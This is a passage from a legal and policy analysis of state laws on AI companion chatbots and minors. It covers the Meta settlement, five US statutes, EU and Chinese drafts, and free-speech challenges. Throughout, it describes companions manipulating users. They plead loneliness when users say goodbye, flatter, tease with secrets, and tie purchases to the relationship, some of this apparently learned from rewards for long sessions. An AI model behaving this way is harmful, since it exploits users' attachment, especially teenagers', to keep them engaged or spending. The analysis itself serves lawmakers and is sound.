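The cases over addictive social media deal with lost time more directly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced a proposed agreement between Meta and 51 attorneys general, who allege that Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use by young people. Users under 18 would have these limits by default:

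- They could use the platforms for two hours a day, unless a parent lifted the limit.
- They would have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent allowed it.
- They would receive no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours.

They could also choose a feed that Meta does not personalise. Meta denies wrongdoing, and in late August the agreement still needed a judge's approval, according to Fortune (2026).

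If a companion app had the same night block, a teenager's conversation would end at midnight whatever the companion said, and nobody would have to decide which sentences were manipulative. The limit on notifications would also stop late messages that urge the user to return. But a time limit restricts comforting conversations as much as pleading ones, and it wouldn't stop the companion from pleading at nine in the evening.

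Users may also move to a competitor. If other platforms agreed to similar terms, Meta would lower its daily limit to one hour and run its night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta presumably doesn't want to lose teenagers to rivals with looser rules, and companion operators would have the same worry.

These limits do not apply to adults. Gambling law offers a better model for them. Many American states let gamblers put themselves on a list that bars them from casinos. An adult could similarly tell a companion app in the afternoon to close at 11 p.m. and refuse to reopen that night. The user could still download a different app, but it wouldn't have the companion they are attached to.

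### Whether parental controls are enough

Ambrose rejects much of this approach. She lists government time limits, the "addiction" narrative, and the scapegoating of sycophancy among the mistakes policymakers should avoid. She argues that families differ, so letting parents adjust their own child's settings works better than applying a single rule to everyone. She considers the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. The bill would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings, and turn off rewards and notifications.

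Her most useful proposal is a "child flag". Parents could mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal information, which addresses The Business Council's complaint about age checks. An operator could also use the flag to switch off its companions' pleas on those devices.

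Ambrose's flag protects a child only if a parent turns it on. The limits in the Meta settlement would apply to every user Meta identified as under 18 until a parent lifted them. Ambrose's approach gives attentive parents more control, while the settlement does more for teenagers whose parents don't know what a companion app is. The experiments on flattery also give some reason to doubt that sycophancy is only a scapegoat.

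Operators could give adults the same controls over their own accounts that parents have over their children's. That would be enough for someone mildly annoyed by a companion's pleas to keep talking. But someone who already can't bring themselves to end a conversation may never open the settings, so for them it matters a great deal whether the pleas are on or off by default.

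## Drafting a statute for companions

A legislature drafting a statute for companions has to make several choices, including the default setting for a companion's pleas. California, Washington, Oregon and New York have already made most of these choices in five laws, which focus on users under 18. Some clauses in these laws match almost word for word, but the states disagree about which chatbots to cover, how an operator should find out a user's age and what counts as compliance.

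### The five laws

California enacted SB 243, the earliest of these laws, in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps against sexual content. SB 243 has no rule on companions' use of guilt or flattery, or on sales.

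Washington and Oregon went further in the spring of 2026, with laws that restrict how companions may prolong conversations with minors. Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on March 24, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington HB 2225* (2026), and Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 a week later, according to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. The law bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* also reports January 1, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes one news report that gave June 1 and warns that an approval memo might change the date.

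In September 2026 California replaced its companion rules for minors. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists fourteen things that operators must try to stop companions from doing with children, limits daily use and restricts advertising. Most of the law takes effect on July 1, 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors but gives no later date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so for six months the state may have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits. The trade group TechNet had raised concerns about overlap between the two laws, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The deletion removes much of that overlap, but a clause keeping the old duties until the new ones began would have avoided the gap.

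| Law | Chatbots it covers | Users who get the child protections | Operator's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Users the operator knows are minors | Give notices and reminders |
| California SB 1119 | The same | Users identified as under 18, or all users | Take reasonable measures against listed conduct |
| Washington HB 2225 | Those able to sustain a relationship | Known minors, or users of a chatbot directed to minors | Take reasonable measures against listed techniques |
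| Oregon SB 1546 | Those designed to simulate a relationship in three specific ways | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Take reasonable measures against listed conduct |
| New York S9051B | Nearly all generative chatbots | Everyone the operator has not checked and found to be an adult | Do not provide the listed features |

### Which chatbots to cover

California and Washington define companions by what they can do. A chatbot counts if it gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, and California adds that it must be able to meet a user's social needs. Character.AI could not escape these definitions by calling itself a role-play app. But the definitions may also cover tutors and general assistants, as *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) points out in an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection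 think tank.

Oregon chose a narrower test. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers software only if it is designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the list joins these features with "and", an operator could argue that its companion falls outside the law once it stops asking unprompted emotional questions, even if it still pleads with teenagers to keep talking at bedtime. New York used almost the same test in a companion law that took effect in November 2025, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*.

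New York's S9051B kept that definition but extended it to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system isn't designed or used as a companion. The law exempts tools for customer service, research and technical assistance, but only if they can't discuss anything else. It also exempts companies' internal tools. The Business Council called the bill's definition overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

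A broad definition of "companion" does little harm if the statute prohibits only narrow conduct. A ban on messages that beg users to stay would not affect a tutoring chatbot that never sends them. The broad definition would also cover people who fall in love with a general chatbot, who need the same protection as Replika's users. It causes problems when the statute applies a long list of restrictions, written for romantic companions, to every chatbot a child might use.

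### How to determine age

SB 243 protects only users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. This standard costs operators little and requires no one to show identification, but it gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. Washington's law also covers companions "directed to minors", which should include an app full of school-age characters whatever its operator claims to know. However, Gluck notes that the law neither defines the phrase nor lets an agency define it.

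Oregon's "knows or has reason to believe" standard is harder to evade. A user who complains about a ninth-grade chemistry test has given the operator reason to believe they are a minor. But operators may have to examine private conversations for such clues, or will at least find it risky to ignore them.

SB 1119 gives operators two ways to decide who gets its child protections. An operator can rely on an age bracket that the user's operating system or app store sends when the user opens the app, with another state age-assurance rule as a fallback. This resembles Ambrose's proposed "child flag" on devices. Or the operator can give everyone the protections, which requires no information about age. It then can't relax the time limits and other defaults for an adult until it actually knows that the user is not a child.

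New York starts from the opposite assumption to SB 243. Operators may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until the attorney general's rules are in effect, the statute sets these terms:

- A user can declare that they are a minor, but an adult's own word is not enough.
- The operator must offer more than one method, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.
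- The operator must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep it.

An operator that checks ages by a proper method but mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult appears to be protected from liability, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. This protection does not extend to operators that never check.

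New York's approach puts the burden on adults. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) expects operators either to remove the restricted features for New York users or to make adults pass an age check. Adults who skip the check would lose a chatbot that offers opinions or remembers an earlier conversation about a sick parent. A state that restricts more features has a greater need for an accurate and private way to check age.

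### Listing messages or banning a purpose

Washington combines a general ban with a list of eight examples. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a companion to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with a minor. The clearest example is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account. An inspector can identify such messages in a transcript without having to determine why the companion sent them.

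Other items on Washington's list depend on purpose. Praise counts only if it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", and a statement about breaks counts only if it is "designed" to discourage them. An operator whose model learned to flatter users in training will say that nobody designed the flattery, and the statute doesn't settle whether choosing the training reward counts as design.

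Oregon also bans simulated loneliness when a user says goodbye, along with any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy. The ban covers only "unsolicited" messages. That limit would be useful if a state extended the rule to adults, because a companion could still protest at bedtime if a widower had asked it to.

Oregon has a separate clause on rewards or affirmations given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a minor spends with a companion. It covers the daily bonuses that some companion apps give. Purpose is fairly easy to prove for these bonuses, because someone had to decide to give users coins for coming back. It is much harder to prove for a warm sentence that emerged from training. A drafter can therefore use a purpose test for features that people build, such as coins and streaks, and specify the forbidden content and timing of messages that a model writes.

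A fixed list of forbidden design features goes out of date, and New York lets its attorney general add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The legislature doesn't have to amend the law for each new feature, but operators can't know in advance what the next rule will forbid. New York also bans outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. This clause is weakest against the worst operators, because their chatbots may have few guardrails to override.

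None of the five laws mentions the teaser, although it kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. The laws' lists focus on sadness, romance and dependence, which are easier to recognise as manipulation. A legislature could fill the gap by prohibiting companions, once a minor has said goodbye, from asking them to stay, expressing distress that they are leaving or offering to reveal something if they continue. The five laws also don't prohibit operators from rewarding a model for keeping users after they say goodbye.

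### Reasonable measures or results

A language model can produce a forbidden sentence even after training and filtering. If a companion pleaded with users to stay in only one of every 100,000 farewells, a service with a million farewells a night would produce ten such pleas a night. Washington, Oregon and SB 1119 deal with this by requiring "reasonable measures". An early version of the Oregon bill, printed by the Oregon Legislative Assembly, provided that an operator "may not cause" the listed conduct, but the legislature softened this before passage.

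The softer standard makes enforcement harder. Even with a transcript of a plea, a regulator still has to show that the operator should have done more, and the operator can point to a filter that looks impressive but catches little.

New York's ban applies to design features that produce the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). An operator could argue that one stray sentence is not a "design feature".

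The FCC held television stations responsible for violations of the host-selling rules, regardless of the precautions they took. But a station can watch a commercial before broadcasting it, while a companion's operator can't read every reply before the user does. That standard still suits conduct that software can detect reliably, such as offering a minor an item from the operator's shop. Tone and flattery are harder to detect, so it is fairer to require only reasonable measures against them, provided that the operator must also measure how often forbidden messages get through.

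### Limiting time by default

SB 1119 is the only one of the five laws that caps use. By default, it limits a child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companions, and it blocks push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

The other laws require reminders or do not regulate time spent. SB 243 and Oregon's law require a reminder every three hours that suggests a break. Washington requires an hourly notice telling minors that the chatbot is not human, but the notice need not mention a break. S9051B adds no reminders to those in New York's 2025 law. A teenager who matched Character.AI's reported average of 80 minutes a day would never see a three-hour reminder or exceed California's daily limit, which therefore affects only unusually heavy users.

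Like the limits in the Meta settlement, California's two-hour cap works without anyone judging individual messages. But it doesn't block use at night, so a companion could still send a teenager pleading messages at midnight if any of the two hours remained.

A cap on time also counts useful conversations. If a general chatbot falls within California's definition, a pupil who spends two hours on an essay with it could not use it again that day unless a parent had raised the limit. Operators would therefore have a reason to make companions prompt children to ask their parents for more time. SB 1119 requires operators to stop companions from encouraging children to circumvent parental controls, but asking a parent for another hour does not circumvent those controls. A drafter could forbid companions to request more time at all.

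### Clauses that resemble advertising law

Washington's list includes soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" with the companion. California's SB 1119 has nearly the same clause. Both clauses resemble a host-selling rule, because they stop a trusted character from using people's affection to sell them things. But neither statute mentions broadcasting, and California's wording is much closer to Washington's than to anything the FCC wrote.

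The clause is also weaker than the host-selling rule. A companion may still sell a minor an outfit as long as it doesn't present the purchase as necessary to the relationship. Saying "I'd look wonderful in this" would probably comply. A drafter who wants the protection that television viewers had would prohibit companions from offering minors anything for sale.

California's SB 1119 forbids showing children cross-context behavioural advertising, which relies on tracking people across different companies' services, and it takes the definition directly from the state's privacy law. It also requires a clear label on any advertisement shown to a child. This is similar to the separation and sponsorship rules in broadcasting, though the text doesn't refer to them. The statute still allows labelled advertisements in the conversation and doesn't say who must deliver them, so an operator could argue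 that a companion may read out a sponsor's message in its own voice if the label is clear enough.

SB 1119 bars operators from using personal information from a child's chat to target advertising, though they may use the child's age, rough location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. For example, the app can show an advertisement for shoes to a girl who writes that she needs running shoes, but it should not use a message saying she hates her body to show her an advertisement for diet pills.

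SB 1119's restriction on advertising within a conversation doesn't apply to recommendations that the user explicitly requests. Without this exception, a child who asked which calculator to buy might get no answer. But the exception also covers paid recommendations. The general labelling rule would still apply to these if they count as advertising, a term the law doesn't define. A companion could also prompt a request, for example by mentioning that it knows a lot about headphones. Limiting the exception to unpaid recommendations that the companion didn't prompt would address both problems.

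New York's most interesting borrowing from advertising law is its definition of deception, which covers outputs with "the capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". The statute gives no source, but the words are very close to an old American test. In 1944 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against the name of a "Rejuvenescence" face cream, on the principle that the law also protects "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". In its 1983 letter, the FTC changed the test to whether a message is likely to mislead people who act reasonably. New York has in effect returned to the older test for minors, so an operator could not defend a companion by arguing that a sensible 15-year-old knows software has no feelings. However, the test applies only to deception about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" and to features that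 the attorney general adds.

Washington's statute makes any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act, so nobody has to prove unfairness separately. A state worried about the missing evidence of injury could copy this provision.

### The goodnight message under the five laws

This table applies each law to the messages in the goodnight example, assuming that the law is in effect, the companion meets the law's definition, and the operator knows the user is 15.

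| Law | "I'll be lonely" | "I have something to reveal" | An outfit "so we can stay close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| California SB 1119 | Probably restricts it as a claim to feel emotion | Unclear. Going to bed might count as taking a break | Probably restricts it as a purchase tied to the relationship |
| Washington HB 2225 | Restricts it as simulated loneliness at a goodbye | Unclear. The general ban on manipulative techniques might apply | Probably restricts it as a purchase tied to the relationship |
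| Oregon SB 1546 | Restricts it as simulated loneliness at a goodbye | Probably no restriction, because it arouses curiosity and not guilt or sympathy | Probably no restriction, because the law has no clause on sales |
| New York S9051B | Bans it as a suggestion of human emotion and an emotional appeal | Unclear. It might count as an emotional appeal | Bans the wording, which implies a personal relationship, but not the sale |

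All four of the newer laws cover the claim of loneliness, and none clearly covers the promised secret.

The outfit example depends largely on the word "necessary" in the California and Washington texts. The operator would argue that the companion described a benefit of the purchase and never threatened to end the relationship. The teenager's lawyer would reply that "so we can stay close" implies they will drift apart without the purchase. Replacing "necessary to maintain" with "helpful to" would settle this in the teenager's favour.

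SB 1119's rule on memory might matter more than any of its rules on wording. By default, companions can't use earlier conversations with a child in later ones. Users aged 16 and over can reopen stored conversations, and an operator with effective safeguards can turn on memory for them by default. Neither exception applies to a 15-year-old. The operator could still offer the outfit on the second day, but unless a parent had changed the setting, the character could not draw on what the teenager had confided the night before.

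### A homework tutor

Most parents would be pleased if an AI math tutor began their 12-year-old daughter's session with "Fractions frustrated you last week, so let's try a few more," and told her "Brilliant! I'm proud of you" when she solved one.

New York's law could prohibit nearly all of this. Expressing pride suggests human emotion, and "brilliant" might be flattery. The remark about frustration brings up the pupil's feelings unprompted, and it may use a personal matter from a previous session. The law also bans any implication that a chatbot has a professional relationship with the user or the role of an authority figure, which comes close to describing a tutor. The exemption for research and technical assistance does not mention education, and it does not apply if the tutor can talk about anything else.

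The operator could comply by having the tutor answer "Correct. Next question." and forget how the pupil felt last week. This would make it a worse tutor, with no obvious gain in safety.

The memory clause can also make a chatbot less safe. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa recounts, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The clause might bar the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. It covers anything learned more than 12 hours earlier "or in any previous user session", and because the law doesn't define a session, the restriction might apply after even an hour's break.

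The other states handle the tutor better. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education. An earlier House text from the Washington State Legislature excluded operators of chatbots "used specifically for educational purposes". The final law exempts only narrow tools for school or instructional settings that follow a curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship. The narrower wording makes it harder for a companion app to avoid the law by adding a spelling quiz, but neither state exempts a general chatbot that helps with homework.

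SB 1119 restricts praise only if it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so a tutor should be able to call a pupil "brilliant" after she solves a hard problem, although "I'm proud of you" might still count as claiming emotion. It is less clear what the tutor may remember. California's ban on memory by default exempts information that enables "user preferences", including "educational settings". That exemption would presumably cover a pupil's chosen grade level, but it might not cover her trouble with fractions.

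One of business groups' main objections to New York's law is its possible effect on tutoring. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council made a similar objection in May to a version that also allowed private lawsuits with punitive damages. The legislature removed the private lawsuits, but the final definition is still broad.

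The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, has replied that innovation must not "come at the expense of children's safety" (Hoodline, 2026). She developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*). Her supporting memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. This is a good argument for a rule against simulated sadness, but not for one that stops a tutor from praising a correct answer. Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

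A more precisely worded statute could restrict companion chatbots while still allowing tutoring chatbots. It could forbid praise that depends on the child staying, returning or spending money, and allow a chatbot to remember facts for schoolwork or safety. A chatbot could then legally say "I'm proud of you" after a correct answer, but not "I'd be so proud if you stayed another hour."

In California the objections were more about cost. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's duties overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that they would cost startups disproportionately. Several children's and privacy groups wanted a stronger bill. The startup objection is stronger against the risk assessments and audits than against the list of forbidden conduct. A small developer can cheaply instruct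 its companion not to plead with children, but testing whether the instruction works costs more.

### Drafts in Europe and China

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would approach the problem through general consumer law. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. A law aimed at those practices could protect adults as well as children, without having to define which chatbots are companions. But to ban addictive design, drafters would have to distinguish companions that people enjoy from those that exploit them, a difficulty American drafters have already met with flattery.

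China's internet regulator issued draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to get a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companionship services.

The draft also required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out, not to obstruct users who wanted to leave, and to stop the service promptly when a user asked to quit by pressing a button or typing a keyword. An American legislature could adapt this rule for adults as well as children. The companion would say goodbye once and then stop, so a court would not have to decide whether a further message expressed loneliness, curiosity or concern.

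## Defending the statute against free-speech and federal preemption challenges

A law requiring an AI companion to say goodbye once and then stop would block messages that the operator's software would otherwise send. An operator could challenge the law under the First Amendment and might also argue that federal law preempts it. The free-speech challenge depends heavily on whether a court treats the companion's words as advertising, ordinary expression, or part of how a product works.

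The FCC's host-selling rules were easier to defend in court because they applied to commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, and to broadcasters, which the Supreme Court has long let the government regulate more closely than other media. In 1997 the Court refused to extend the weaker broadcasting standard to the internet, so a law on AI companions can rely only on the weaker protection for commercial speech, and only where it regulates selling.

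### The tests for advertising and required notices

*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) sets the standard for restrictions on commercial speech. New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity, in order to save energy. The Supreme Court assessed the ban in four steps:

1. Advertising has First Amendment protection only if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading.
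2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not go further than necessary.

New York lost at the fourth step because its ban also stopped utilities from promoting products that save energy. The Court later accepted a reasonable fit at that step, but in 1993 it required the government to show that the harm is real and that the restriction will materially reduce it.

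In the goodnight example, the companion offers a 15-year-old an outfit "so we can stay close". If buying it changes nothing about how the companion behaves, the offer is misleading and fails the first step, so a state can ban it. If the offer is honest, the state's rule has to pass the other three steps. Protecting minors is a substantial interest, and a rule that moves sales to a separate shop screen restricts little speech, because the teenager can still see what is for sale. The third step is the hardest, since Kunkel's experiment on host-selling tested much younger children.

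An operator can't avoid this standard by combining a sales offer with affectionate conversation. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), a company that sold housewares at parties in student dormitories argued that its demonstrations also taught students how to run a home. The Court still treated the demonstrations as commercial speech because the company could have sold housewares without the lessons. The same reasoning applies to a companion, which can be affectionate without selling anything.

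The companion's plea on the first night, "I'll be lonely", is probably not commercial speech. The Supreme Court looks for an advertising format, a reference to a product and an economic motive. The plea meets only the last of these, which is not enough on its own. Newspaper articles are not advertisements just because the publisher profits when people keep reading.

Courts judge required notices under a separate test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial". A required notice must also be reasonably related to preventing deception, justified, and not unduly burdensome.

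A notice that a companion is an AI fits this test well. An operator could object that *Zauderer* concerned an advertisement, and that this notice would interrupt a conversation that isn't advertising. It could also cite a 2018 decision in which the Court rejected a notice that California required unlicensed pregnancy centres to give, partly because the state had offered only a hypothetical reason for it. A state should therefore collect evidence that some users misunderstand what they are talking to. One notice at the start of a session is easier to justify than Washington's hourly reminders.

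Health warnings are more open to legal challenge because companies dispute the science behind them. A federal judge blocked Colorado's warning for young social media users in 2025, and the state has appealed. In a complaint against a similar Minnesota law, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for large technology companies, argues that such warnings force companies to deliver the state's preferred message. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the group made the same argument against New York in November 2026. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports a challenge to California's warnings. A notice that reads "this character is software" would avoid the scientific dispute that "this character may damage your mental health" would raise.

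### Whether a companion's words are speech

Operators argue that the First Amendment fully protects their companions' conversations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the amendment barred every private injury claim over those conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

The best precedent for operators is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection even though companies sell them for profit and players' actions change their content. In a joint comment to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) apply this reasoning to chatbots. They note that developers must choose a model's personality and manner during training, and they consider those choices expressive.

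The opposing view is that a chatbot's talk is a product feature, like a slot machine's sounds. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". This was one trial judge's ruling, made before the parties had presented evidence, and no appeals court will review it because the case later settled.

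The same judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. This argument may matter more in the long run, because people can have a right to read words whether or not the software that produced them has any rights. For example, a widower who wants his AI companion to object when he says good night would be a sympathetic plaintiff in a challenge to the statute.

Both sides can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A companion that pleads with users to stay because training rewarded long sessions resembles such a feed, since nobody at the company chose that behavior. A companion that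 a writer deliberately made clingy is more like a character in a novel.

On that reasoning, the same sentence could receive different protection depending on how the companion produced it. An inspector with only a transcript couldn't tell which case applied. A legislature would be wise to assume that courts will treat a companion's words as speech, and to write clauses that could still survive a free-speech challenge.

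A state could also regulate training, for example by banning companies from rewarding a model for keeping users talking after they say goodbye. Such a ban would not forbid any particular sentence. In a 2025 case over a California law, a federal appeals court held that NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. A state could use similar reasoning to defend a rule on training, but technology companies have since brought a new challenge to the California law. Elon Musk's xAI goes further and argues that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026).

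### The evidence a court would demand

If a court treats a companion's words as fully protected speech, a ban on flattery or on claims to have feelings faces strict scrutiny, because it applies to some messages and not others. The state must then prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, a test that few laws pass.

*Brown* shows that the state would need more than correlational evidence of harm. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychological studies. The Court found that most of the studies showed only a correlation with aggression, and that any effects were small and no different from those of cartoons. It struck down the law, holding that children have free-speech rights too and that a state can't invent a new category of forbidden speech for them.

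The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues avoid one of California's problems, because they used random assignment to show that some replies made people stay. However, they did not measure harm. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affects judgement, but they tested general chatbots. Both teams tested adults, so neither set of experiments would be enough to support a law about teenagers and companions.

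This makes the subliminal advertising precedent much less appealing. The FCC could condemn hidden messages "whether effective or not", but a state defending a ban on fully protected speech would have to show that the speech does harm.

A state also cannot restrict a companion's plea just because it is persuasive. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescription records to tailor their sales pitches. The Court struck down the restriction and held that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". A legislature therefore has a better case if it justifies a companion law by pointing to deception, minors' inexperience, or a specific injury than if it presents the law as protection from influence.

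*Sorrell* also affects rules on data. Vermont had left many others free to use the same records, so its law appeared to target one kind of speaker. The Court suggested that a broader privacy rule with few exceptions might have survived. California's SB 1119, which stops operators from using what a child confides to target advertising, is easier to defend as part of a general limit on using children's conversations.

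The state's best argument for banning companions from claiming to have feelings is that a line like "I'll be lonely" is a seller's false statement about its own product. An operator would answer that the line is fiction, and that the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. The state's argument is fairly good when the user is a 15-year-old who might believe the companion, but weak when the user is an adult who asked it to role-play.

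*Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001) is the closest precedent on shielding children from advertising. Massachusetts had banned outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Supreme Court accepted that advertising encourages young people to use tobacco, but found the ban too broad. By the companies' estimate, it covered up to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield, so adults there would have seen almost no advertising for these products. The Court also rejected a ban on indoor advertisements lower than five feet from the floor near schools, because children could still see advertisements placed higher.

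A rule for AI companions can avoid the first of these mistakes because an operator, unlike a billboard owner, can switch off sales or pleas for minors alone. The Court did uphold the state's rule requiring shops to keep tobacco behind the counter, because it governed how companies sold the product and still let customers buy it. Selling a companion's outfits on a separate shop screen works in much the same way.

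### Age checks and time limits

To apply different rules to minors, an operator has to know which users are minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made pornography sites check visitors' ages. Because minors have no right to see the material, the Court treated the burden on adults' right to see it as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny.

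Most conversations with AI companions are not obscene for minors, so *Paxton* helps defend rules on sexual role-play but is much less useful for defending rules on conversations about homework or loneliness. New York is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than California because adults who skip its age check lose ordinary features.

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) shows how a state can reduce this risk. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required businesses either to estimate users' ages or to give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. The court lifted an order blocking this requirement because it was not clear that the requirement kept anyone from any content. The court also rejected the assumption that estimating age always requires collecting more private data, since California had offered evidence of methods that did not.

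SB 1119 gives operators a similar choice, but its protections for children include time limits and restrictions on what a companion may say. An operator that applied them to everyone would restrict adults' conversations, so the comparison is only partly helpful.

Time limits stop people from speaking and listening, even though they look neutral because they do not depend on what the companion says. NetChoice sued over a Virginia law that limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform, as Roth reported for The Verge. In a later complaint against Nebraska, NetChoice (2026) cites a February 2026 ruling from Virginia, apparently in the earlier suit, as one of several that rejected restrictions on minors' access to protected speech.

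Virginia let parents change its limit, as California does with its two-hour cap. That may not satisfy the First Amendment, because in *Brown* the Court doubted that a state can restrict children's access to speech on the chance that their parents would disapprove. A state would do better to require a control that parents can switch on, though this would protect fewer teenagers. Meta's proposed time limits avoid most of this problem because Meta agreed to them in a settlement.

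### Clauses that are too vague

A law can also fail because companies can't tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when speech is involved. The part of *Bonta* that California lost is the main warning for companion laws.

California's code barred businesses from using dark patterns to lead children to do anything the business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The Ninth Circuit kept this ban on hold, reasoning that the phrase could cover anything from financial exploitation to sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings, and that a product with millions of young users might break the law because of one child's reaction. An intentional violation could bring a penalty of up to $7,500 per child.

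Sleep loss is the injury a regulator would want to attribute to a companion's bedtime plea to keep talking. The ruling does not stop a state from protecting teenagers' sleep, but the statute has to name the harm or, better, describe the forbidden conduct. Washington's ban on simulating loneliness when a minor wants to leave describes the conduct. The state's clause on praise "designed to foster emotional attachment" is much easier to challenge.

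EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could remove the vague words and keep the ban on manipulation. The privacy group adds that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit them. The spring 2026 version of SB 1119 instead covered psychological harm only if it was severe and foreseeable in "a reasonable child", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). This standard would keep one unusually sensitive user's reaction from deciding a case, though people could still disagree about what counts as severe.

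In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting California's code, sees these rulings as an important shift in favour of such laws. Her reading is fair for rules on data and design, but *Bonta* supports companion laws less than it may seem to.

California won much of the case because NetChoice had challenged the whole code at once. A challenger who does this must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, which was hard because the code could apply to ride-hailing and payment apps as well as publishers. Challengers could describe the full range of an AI companion law much more easily, since it covers only chatbots and nearly everything it regulates involves words.

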